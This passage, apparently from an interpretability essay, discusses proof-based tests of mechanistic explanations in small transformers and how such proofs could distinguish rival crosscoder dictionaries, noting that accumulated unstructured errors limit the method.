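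Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on small transformers trained to find the largest number, and checked that the strategies carried over to 151 networks with different seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. A strategy that works across seeds is evidence of universality in the causal sense, because the proof has to account for the computation all the way to the output.

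This kind of test could also distinguish the two dictionaries of French and legal text. Suppose a later step in the network responds only to legal text. In the plain dictionary, that step depends on one latent. In the rival, it depends on the difference between two latents, so a proof has to account for both and for how their errors combine. The linear map between the networks doesn't remove this distinction between the dictionaries, because the distinction comes from what the later step does with the activations.

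The method is still far from working on the models that crosscoders usually compare. Gross and colleagues found that small errors with no obvious structure build up from step to step, and that this is a major obstacle to short proofs. A dictionary that leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained would add many such errors at the first step.
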